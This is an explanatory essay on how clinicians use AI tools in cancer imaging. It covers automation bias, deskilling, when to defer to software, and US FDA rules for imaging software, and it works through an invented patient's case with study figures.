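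The software tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" for those that looked highly suspicious. The safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged such a mammogram to be normal. It displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although each mammogram had a second reader who might have caught some of them.

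The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. This is the closest we have to a real-world rate of rejected advice, but nobody yet knows how much of the advice was right. The rejections were under-reliance if many of those women develop cancer in the next two or three years, but if few do, the radiologists spared them unnecessary tests.

The normal tags could lead radiologists to make the opposite mistake. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms are tagged normal. The same bias could also make them miss cancers. Among mammograms that the software classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) in the AI group, compared with 25 in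 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the control group.

That difference is weak evidence at most, because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software. Radiologists using the software also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal tags (1.2% against 1.1%), which would be unexpected if they were barely looking at those mammograms. Counting the interval cancers among women with normal tags would be a better test.

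Hospitals across the United States adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection software for mammograms. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames both how radiologists read alongside the software and how hospitals evaluated it. Newer results are much better, but they come from particular products used in particular ways, mostly in programmes where two radiologists read each mammogram.

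### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians who get used to a tool might also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

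The 19 doctors were experienced, and a fall of six percentage points matters because an adenoma left in the bowel can become a cancer. But the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, since doctors using AI in the second period found them in 25.3% of patients, which was below the rate before AI arrived.

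Even if AI caused the fall, loss of skill is only one explanation. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. This would be just as bad for patients, but better habits might fix it quickly, while lost skill would need retraining. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test them all without it.

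Another worry is that trainees may never acquire the skill. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. Two feared that trainees who relied on it heavily would not develop their own confidence and intuition. One compared them to people who learn to drive only in automatic cars and never learn to change gear.

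Seven of the 18 worried about automation bias or dependence on AI, but they mostly described it as a future danger, once the software became more accurate. The mammography experiments suggest it is already a problem, and Taib's readers had many years of experience. One radiologist thought AI would make them more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes.

When asked what made them trust a tool, 17 of the 18 radiologists mentioned accuracy and reliability, and all 18 mentioned the time it took or saved. Sixteen said the institution behind it mattered, and most of those preferred universities and hospitals to companies. These are sensible reasons for choosing a tool, but they don't help a radiologist recognise when a good tool gives a wrong output. The interviews also cannot show how the radiologists behave at work. Automation bias is hard to notice in oneself, so a small group of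 volunteers may well underestimate it.

### Which countermeasures work?

Many papers recommend ways to reduce these mistakes, but few experiments compare a countermeasure with ordinary use of the same tool.

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the software's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. Wrong output can still reduce accuracy when readers do this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of general X-rays, participants gave their own answer before seeing the software's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These falls are far smaller than the drop in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

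In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one group of radiologists read every case alone before seeing any predictions, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. Reading first also doesn't guarantee that clinicians will reconsider the case afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who read mammograms and then saw the software's assessment. They sometimes changed a category because the software's assessment alerted them to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the software more than their own first judgement.

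**Showing uncertainty.** The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, explaining how the system reaches it and making users feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these ideas. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities, but the radiologists still did worse when the software's predictions were uncertain. The studies in the previous section found that explanations do not reliably help clinicians spot errors.

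Clinicians can be trained by showing them a tool's mistakes before they use it, but there is little evidence on whether this works. The 50 examples in the X-ray experiment did not prevent the errors in reasoning, and without an untrained group the experiment can't show whether the examples reduced those errors. A warning alone may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Teaching clinicians about their own accuracy might work better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI.

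If uncertain predictions do the most harm, a tool could withhold them. The software in the PRAIM study did this for about 39% of the mammograms in the AI group, showing neither a normal tag nor an alert. The results were good, but the software also made radiologists read each mammogram before seeing any alert, so it is unclear which feature helped.

Two studies calculated what would happen if software decided some cases alone, but neither tried this on patients. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide the work. Even when they treated a missed diagnosis as very harmful, the software would decide about half of the cases alone, and radiologists would handle the rest, mostly without seeing its prediction. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the software tagged as normal. The detection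 rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%, but that screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those mammograms.

Taib and colleagues suggest adjusting the software to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem better at dismissing false alarms than at finding cancers the software missed. This would put more marks on healthy women's images. The readers in their study spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

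**Double reading.** A second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes, and may be more willing to correct software than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by a person or a program. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would decide correctly were about twice as high if the program had made it. But the program also raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%). Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the program had correctly flagged.

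A second reader offers less protection if both readers see the same misleading output. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other judged the images without its marks. In MASAI, a low score meant that only one radiologist read the mammogram. If Ruth's tumour had scored 3 instead of 10, she would have had only one reader, and the software's mistake would have reassured that reader.

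## Should a clinician give way when the tool disagrees?

Researchers can count cases of wrong deference because they know which patients have cancer, but a clinician deciding whether to defer doesn't know. The clinician's own judgement and the tool's output are two conflicting pieces of evidence, and it helps to estimate how likely cancer is given both before arguing about which has more authority.

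### One disagreement in numbers

Suppose the radiologist at Ruth's ultrasound appointment had judged the patch harmless while the software rated it suspicious. Of every 1,000 women with a patch like hers, 100 have cancer, so the prior probability (the probability before anyone reads the scan) is 10%. The radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and the software 85%, and both have a specificity of 90%.

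| Result | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist clears the patch | 20 | 810 | 2% |
| Software flags the patch | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| Both happen, errors independent | 17 | 81 | 17% |
| Both happen, software catches half of the missed cancers | 10 | 81 | 11% |

Independence means that the software does as well on the 20 cancers the radiologist misses as on the others, and so catches 17 of them. The calculation is quicker with odds:

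odds of cancer = (1/9) × (0.85/0.10) × (0.20/0.90) = 0.21

The prior odds of cancer here are 1 to 9. The software flags women with cancer 8.5 times as often as women without it, and the radiologist clears women with cancer 0.22 times as often as women without it. If the software flags a woman and the radiologist clears her, her odds of cancer are therefore 1/9 × 8.5 × 0.22, or about 0.21 to 1, which is a probability of 17%.

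The clinician's and the tool's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, software that flagged the most suspicious 10% of mammograms caught 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers weren't yet visible at screening, so the software probably catches more than 38% of the ones a radiologist could have seen.

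The software and radiologists often find different cancers, though. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screenings, with the software set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The software found 1,292 cancers and the first readers found 1,291. The software found 126 interval cancers and the radiologists 39, while the radiologists found more of the cancers that screening detected.

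False alarms can overlap too, which pushes the probability back up. If half of the software's 90 false alarms fall on women whom the radiologist also wrongly suspects, only 45 fall on women the radiologist has cleared. If the software also catches 10 cancers the radiologist missed, the probability is 10 in 55, or 18%. A hospital therefore needs to know how the tool performs on the cases its clinicians clear, which it can't work out from the maker's overall sensitivity and specificity.

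The PRAIM study comes close to measuring how often the tool is right when it disagrees with a clinician. Based on figures from Eisemann and colleagues, at least 9% of the safety-net alerts, each of which contradicted a radiologist, were for women with cancer. That is high for a screening programme that detects cancer in about six women in 1,000, and it reflects how rarely the software raised an alert.

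### From a probability to an action

Seventeen per cent is neither a yes nor a no. What to do depends on the treatment threshold, the probability above which acting does more good than harm:

threshold = H / (H + B)

H is the harm of acting when the patient has no cancer, and B is the benefit of acting when she has it. If finding a cancer is worth 30 unnecessary biopsies, the threshold for a biopsy is 1/31, or about 3%. Ruth should then have the biopsy whether her probability of cancer is 17% or 11%. She would not have had one based on the radiologist's estimate of 2% alone.

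If doctors instead started chemotherapy at a 17% probability of cancer, 83 of every 100 women treated would have no cancer and would get only the side effects. If that harm is four times the benefit of starting at once for a woman who has cancer, chemotherapy is justified only when the probability is above 80%. Doctors can also do a biopsy first, which within days moves the probability close to 0% or 100%, and then decide about treatment.

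The difference between 17% and 11% matters only when the threshold lies between them. Suppose a needle can't reach the patch, so the only way to examine it is an operation whose benefit is six times its harm. The threshold is then 14%, and the decision depends on how much the radiologist's mistakes overlap with the software's.

In the biopsy case, the radiologist does not have to give way. The radiologist can rightly keep believing that the patch is probably harmless and still send Ruth for a biopsy.

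### Following the more accurate party

Some philosophers think the clinician should defer to the tool. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss two versions of this view in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will follow a superior system, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens have doubts about opaque algorithms, but think it is reasonable to defer when the algorithm has learned from several experts.

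Of 98 women in Ruth's position, where the software flags cancer and the radiologist does not, 81 have no cancer. The radiologist is right in most of these disagreements, even though the software in the example is slightly more accurate, because cancer is uncommon in this group. Deferring to the software for its greater accuracy would mean treating Ruth's patch as cancer. If the radiologist suspected cancer and the software did not, the probability of cancer would be 13%, and the software would usually be right. The prior probability of cancer would have to exceed about 35% before the software's flag was more likely to be correct than the radiologist's all-clear.

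Always deferring to the software also works poorly for the 1,000 women. One end of each range below is the result if the software and the radiologist make errors independently, and the other is the result if the software catches half of the cancers the radiologist misses.

| Who has a biopsy | Cancers missed | Women biopsied without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Those the radiologist suspects | 20 | 90 |
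| Those the software flags | 15 | 90 |
| Those either one suspects | 3 to 10 | 171 |
| Those both suspect | 25 to 32 | 9 |

If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the best policy is to do a biopsy whenever either the radiologist or the software suspects cancer. Following only the software is better than following only the radiologist, but both policies ignore one of the two assessments.

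The argument for deference is stronger when a clinician can add nothing to the tool's output. That might be true of some predictions from scans, but someone would have to show it. Nobody has measured how well Ruth's oncologist predicts recurrence, so there is no figure to compare with the tool's. Pozzi and colleagues add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI would do in practice, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. (Whether a clinician who refuses to defer is negligent is a legal question, with a different test.)

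### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". If a diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, another physician must give an opinion. If the system agrees, nobody needs to do anything more.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from disagreements between doctors. Two doctors with similar training and the same evidence are peers, so each should lose some confidence on learning that the other disagrees, and they can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A tool can't take part in that exchange. Even if it provides a heat map or a list of features, the doctor has to interpret them. The physician in charge therefore has to either justify overruling the output or accept it, when nobody can argue with it or defend it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record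 who gives a contrary diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They think the first doctor is not entitled to simply adopt the colleague's view.

That seems right, but the dead colleague's opinion is still evidence. Kempt and Nagel consider this reply and answer that doctors treat a second opinion as an equal's judgement rather than another test result. They have a point about human opinions, but a tool's flag can raise a probability from 2% to 17% without the tool being anyone's equal, just as a blood test can.

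Their rule can still be useful. Suppose a second radiologist, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, looks at Ruth's scan. The probability rises from 17% to 63% if the second radiologist is also suspicious, and falls to about 4% if not. The second opinion would therefore determine whether to operate, since the threshold for the operation is 14%. It would be unnecessary for the biopsy, since even 4% is above that threshold of 3%.

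A more serious problem is that the rule requires no review when the doctor and the tool agree, even if both are wrong. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that a doctor needs to justify agreeing with the tool as well as overruling it. The figures for the 100 women with cancer support this view. If the radiologist and the software make independent errors, they both miss only three of the cancers. If the software catches just half of the cancers the radiologist misses, they both miss ten. The rule would not require a review in any of these cases, so more cancers go unreviewed when the radiologist and the software share more mistakes.

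Extra reviews take time. In GEMINI, a screening study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 cases (12.4%) for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 cases, including ten of the 11 cancers, so finding the last one took 449 more reviews. Most cancer decisions can wait a few days for a second doctor, but Pozzi and colleagues object that some medical decisions can't, giving the example of a blood clot in the lung.

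### Does a human veto make patients safer?

Many guidelines call for a "human in the loop", a person who can overrule the software. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such guidelines, including those of the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, leave that person to decide when to overrule it. They also warn that overruling can do harm, although their example comes from outside medicine, a rollercoaster crash in which staff had overridden a computerised safety system.

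*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers took mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled disagreements as they would in the clinic, a step called arbitration. One centre also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the next 39 months, so "sensitivity" here includes cancers that nobody found until the following screening round.

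| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, reader plus software | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity, reader plus software | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Specificity, two human readers | 91.3% | 96.5% |

With the software, reviewers at arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and dismissed about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of about 33 to 1. By these figures the reviewers did well, since about 3% of the women they dismissed had cancer, compared with 20% of those they recalled. Arbitration was worthwhile if a delayed diagnosis is less than about 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

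The great majority of the flags that the reviewers overruled were wrong, but they also overruled most of the correct early warnings. Before arbitration, the reader and the software together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, twice the share that two human readers had. After arbitration, the shares were 9% with the software and 6% for the two human readers. The screening centres would save an estimated 40% of reading time and find about as many cancers as before.

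Misplaced marks may partly explain why readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. The researchers could check the marked location in 84 of these cases. In 36, the software had marked the wrong place, so a reader who looked there would have found nothing. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. Better marks might help readers catch some of these cancers. Another option is to send a woman for further imaging when the software's score is very high, even if no reader can see why.

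For treatment advice, a doctor's veto helps on average only if the doctor can tell which recommendations are wrong, and the reader experiments suggest that this is difficult. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor changes ten of its recommendations. If seven of those ten were correct, and the doctor's changes put the other three right, the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86. A hospital still needs someone with the power to overrule the tool, because a scanner update can make a good tool fail suddenly, however well it performed on average in a trial.

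### Facts the tool never saw

A clinician has the best reason to keep to her own judgment when she has information the tool lacks. Suppose Ruth's radiologist has an old scan showing the same patch, unchanged for six years, and only one in 100 women with such a history has cancer. With the same two readings, the probability of cancer falls from 17% to 2%, and Ruth no longer needs a biopsy. In GEMINI, the reviewers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at earlier mammograms, which the software could not use.

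The extra fact has to be separate from the radiologist's impression of the current scan, which is already in the calculation. Citing that impression again as clinical experience would count it twice. Extra information can also mislead. In the London study, 75% of the women with cancer whom the readers wrongly dismissed had earlier images on file, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the software. Readers said the earlier images had influenced their decision in about two-thirds of those cases.

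Tumour boards often have information that treatment software lacks. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, reports that recommendations from programs based on guideline decision trees matched the boards' decisions in 81% to 95% of cases. In one study of 118 breast cancer cases, the boards' reasons for departing from the software's recommendations included unusual tumour features, other illnesses and a place in a clinical trial. In a colorectal study, the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the cases in which the board and the software differed.

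Other departures are harder to judge. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, a review of breast cancer care, found that boards follow guidelines less often for older patients and tend to give them milder treatment. Some of those patients are too frail for the standard drugs. Others may be missing treatment that would have helped them, and a disagreement with the software might be the only sign.

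### A tumour board against a guideline program

As with Watson for Oncology, agreement rates can't show whether the board or the program is right. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a careful test in blood cancers. A program called HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing its output. They agreed in 53 of 64 cases, or 83%. If each case had only two options and errors were independent, a board and a program that were each right 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases. They would also agree in 82% of cases if one were always right and the other were right 82% of the time.

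High agreement can still be a reason to use a program. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish delegating a task because the machine does it better from delegating it to save resources. A program that nearly always matches the board may save time. To show that it is better than the board, researchers have to look at the cases where the two differ.

*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 728 patients and the tumour boards at four regional cancer hospitals. The system it tests gives a language model the patient's data and the official American guidelines. The model drafts a recommendation and then, in a separate step, scores how well the draft fits the guideline. The system withholds any draft that scores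 below 80%.

| Who decided | Patients | Minutes per case | Diagnosis or plan changed within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 226 | 36.9 | 28% |
| System alone | 206 | 22.4 | 24% |
| Board and system | 147 | 29.2 | 15% |

For another 149 patients, a non-specialist doctor used the system, and the study mainly surveyed those doctors. In the combined group, the board met again whenever its decision differed from the system's. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule, except that the same board gave the second opinion. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan don't report how often the board met again, what it then decided, or any other rate of agreement.

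The drop from 28% to 15% is encouraging, but it has several possible explanations. The paper doesn't explain how patients ended up in each group, so the combined group may have had simpler cases. All the patients were 60 or younger, newly diagnosed and free of other serious illness. Their average age was 38, which is unusually young when lung cancer was the most common diagnosis. Doctors may also hesitate to change a plan that matches both a board's and a computer's recommendations. A change doesn't necessarily mean the original plan was wrong, since the tumour may not have responded or the patient may have changed her mind.

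Some of the numbers conflict as well. In the combined group, 20 patients had a change of plan, but only 19 had a change of diagnosis or plan. The average preparation and decision times for that group add up to 31.8 minutes, not the reported 29.2. The results are a reason to run a randomised trial, but they can't show whether the board or the system was right about any patient.

A better study design starts with the cases where the tool and the clinician disagree. Wang, Hekmat and colleagues asked a panel of experienced oncologists to compare Watson for Oncology's options with the treatments that clinicians at a Thai hospital had chosen. Panels have their own habits and can be wrong, so the strongest evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients in these cases to the tool's recommendation or the clinician's and compared how they fared.

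### Whose threshold?

The thresholds so far have used invented weights for harm and benefit. In a real case, many of those weights depend on the patient's preferences. One woman may want a biopsy at a 2% probability of cancer because she couldn't sleep without an answer. Another may have had three needless biopsies already and prefer a repeat scan in three months unless the probability is above 20%. At 17%, the first woman should have the biopsy and the second can reasonably wait.

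The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem with Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Some patients would trade part of that time for fewer side effects. The ASCO Post's *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* makes a similar point about guidelines, which put survival first, although many people may care more about quality of life or spending less time in hospital.

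Suppose treatment A gives a 70% chance of being alive after five years and leaves 30% of patients with permanent nerve damage. Treatment B gives a 66% chance and leaves 5% with nerve damage. A program that ranks treatments by survival puts A first. But choosing A over B raises the chance of survival by 4 percentage points and the risk of nerve damage by 25. A patient who considers permanent nerve damage more than about a sixth as bad as dying within five years (4/25 = 0.16), as a violinist might, should choose B.

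One reply is that the software only advises, and the doctor and patient can still discuss the list. Di Nucci and colleagues stress the difference between delegating advice and delegating a decision, though they concede that Watson gave advice by producing the ranking it was supposed to help doctors with. McDougall answers that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, not come in as a reaction to it. A patient who sees option A in green at the top of the screen has to argue against it, and she may not know that the order reflects a choice about what matters. McDougall wants software that can rank the options by each patient's goals. Even a simple version that showed survival and side effects separately, without a ranking, would avoid hiding the choice about what matters.

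Patients' values don't change the probability of cancer. A woman who dreads surgery may decline a biopsy of a patch that has a 17% chance of being cancer, but her doctor should tell her that figure before asking what she wants.

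## When is imaging software a medical device in the United States, and what must its maker show?

The maker of a tool like Ruth's recurrence predictor needs the FDA's permission to sell it to American hospitals, because the tool analyses an MRI scan. A program that read only her written diagnosis and listed suitable chemotherapy drugs might not need permission.

### The four criteria

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exception applies. Congress created an exception for some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it interprets the exception in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

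1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

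Imaging software fails the first criterion if it does anything with the content of the image. The FDA counts enhancing an image, measuring a nodule and identifying normal structures as processing or analysis. Its definition of a medical image covers pathology slides and skin photographs as well as scans. All five tools in Ruth's case are therefore devices, including the one that only measured her tumour.

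The first criterion depends on the type of input, not on how much harm a mistake could do. A program that measures a tumour on a scan is a device, while one that ranks chemotherapy drugs may not be, even though the wrong drug could hurt Ruth far more than a millimetre's error in measurement. The usual defence of this rule is that an oncologist can check a list of drugs against the diagnosis and the guideline, but can't repeat the calculation that turned an MRI into a score.

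That defence is weaker when one program relies on another's output. The FDA treats the written results of legally marketed imaging software as medical information. A second program could therefore take "22 millimetres" from Ruth's report and use it to suggest treatments without analysing an image. If the first program had outlined the wrong area, the second would base its suggestions on a wrong measurement, and the FDA might have reviewed only the first program.

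Six examples show where the boundary lies. The first is Ruth's tool, and the others are shortened versions of the FDA's own examples.

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts recurrence from an MRI scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Suggests drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants | Device | It analyses a pattern from a sequencing machine |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram from the written report, without disclosing which facts it used | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
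| Lists lung cancer drugs that match a mutation result the doctor enters | Not a device | It uses a finished test result |
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by published results and shows the studies | Not a device | The doctor can review the studies |
| Drafts a summary and one diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It makes a single recommendation and analyses no image |

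The software in the mammogram example fails only the fourth criterion. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and stated its purpose and intended users. But the doctor could not find out which items in the patient's record the software used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables had most influenced the recommendation.

Watson for Oncology, which did not read images, would probably have had trouble meeting the same criterion. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested their software. The journal articles that Watson displayed don't provide that description, because its ranking came largely from a few specialists' preferences.

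### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and published a minor correction on January 29. The guidance describes how the agency intends to apply the law and is not binding.

The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion, even when only one made medical sense. The FDA still interprets the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules for single-recommendation software (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should judge what is clinically appropriate.

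The FDA also gives examples of risk scores that it does not intend to regulate, such as one that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A calculator that estimated Ruth's risk of recurrence from her age, tumour size and lymph nodes would resemble that example. A calculator that also analysed her MRI would be a device. Her oncologist could therefore see two percentages side by side in her record, with only one from software the FDA had reviewed.

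The new guidance also leaves more room for language models in radiology. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects little effect on ordinary imaging AI, but notes that a program can now turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist must review, revise and finalise. Lotter acknowledges that the program may make a wrong recommendation and the radiologist may miss it.

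The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for regulating software that supports urgent decisions, since a doctor in a hurry has little time to consider other information. In 2022 it considered urgency under the third criterion, but it now does so under the fourth. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency's only source on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics article.

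Better evidence now suggests that the FDA's concern is too narrow. In the mammography experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues, wrong output misled the radiologists even though they were not handling emergencies. A doctor with the time and information to review a recommendation may still not review it well. But the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides, and the FDA suggests that developers may need to test this with users only "in some cases".

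Software that analyses images, supports urgent decisions or advises patients is still a device. Covington also notes that the guidance does not directly address AI, although the FDA had announced it as part of its work on AI.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most cancer imaging software is in class II, for moderate risk, and reaches the market through a 510(k) submission. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

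If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own requirements, and later products can use the first one as a predicate. The third route, premarket approval, is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The maker has to provide valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually including a clinical study. The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a device only through premarket approval.

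The required route for a type of software can change. The first detection program for mammograms, ImageChecker, went through premarket approval in 1998. In 2020 the FDA moved that kind of software from class III to class II, so later products could use 510(k).

De Novo requests are now rare. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a count by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 59 of them in radiology. Only two were De Novos, and they took 328 and 485 days. The median was 170.5 days for an ordinary 510(k) and 29 days for a "special" 510(k), a shorter review for certain changes to a maker's own device.

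Software that predicts breast cancer from images shows how a De Novo grant can lead to a later 510(k) clearance. In May 2025, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Clairity's Allix5, sold as Clairity Breast (Innolitics, 2025). In November 2026, it gave DeepHealth's Mammo Risk a 510(k) clearance. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026), Mammo Risk is the first such product for 3D mammograms. From January 2027, American clinics will have a billing code for tracking the use of these predictions, partly to collect evidence that could inform payment decisions.

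### Classes of radiology software

Within class II, the intended use decides which type of radiology device a product belongs to and what its maker has to show.

| Type | What the clinician gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A place in the queue or an alert | MammoSightAI (2026) |
| Detection | Marks on suspicious areas | ImageChecker (1998) |
| Diagnosis | A rating of a lesion that someone has already found | Koios DS 3.8 (2026) |
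| Detection and diagnosis | Marks with ratings | MammoScreen 5 (2026) |

The 2026 examples come from records in the FDA's public database for MammoSightAI (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026), Koios DS and MammoScreen. Another diagnosis product, RevealAI-Lung, compares a lung nodule with a database of earlier nodules and gives a similarity score (Innolitics, 2026).

US regulations require different evidence for diagnosis and triage software. The maker of diagnosis software must provide tests showing that clinicians read images better with the product than without it, while the maker of triage software must show that it sorts cases effectively. If a radiologist treats a low place in the queue as a sign that a mammogram is normal, they are using triage software for diagnosis, and its maker may have no evidence that it works for that purpose.

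### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software, this could mean a new submission whenever the maker retrains a model or supports another scanner. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises such changes in advance, along with the maker's test for each one and the result needed to pass. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

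The plans can be narrow. ArteraAI Breast, which predicts the spread of breast cancer from tissue slides, has a plan for adding new slide scanners and file formats. Its algorithm is locked, so it does not learn from new patients. For each added scanner, the maker has to repeat the kind of validation it did for the first one. The plan addresses scanner changes, which are one of the main causes of failure in a new clinic, but it doesn't help if treatment improves and the predicted risks become too high.

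### TumorSight Risk

TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared in October 2026, closely resembles Ruth's invented tool. It combines a routine breast MRI with pathology and clinical data to estimate a woman's chance of being free of recurrence after five and ten years. According to OncLive, the clearance covers adults with stage I to IIIA hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer, and clinicians should use the result alongside other clinical and pathological factors. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears AI-powered, MRI-derived Prognostic Tool for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence* (2026) reports that the result can be available before surgery.

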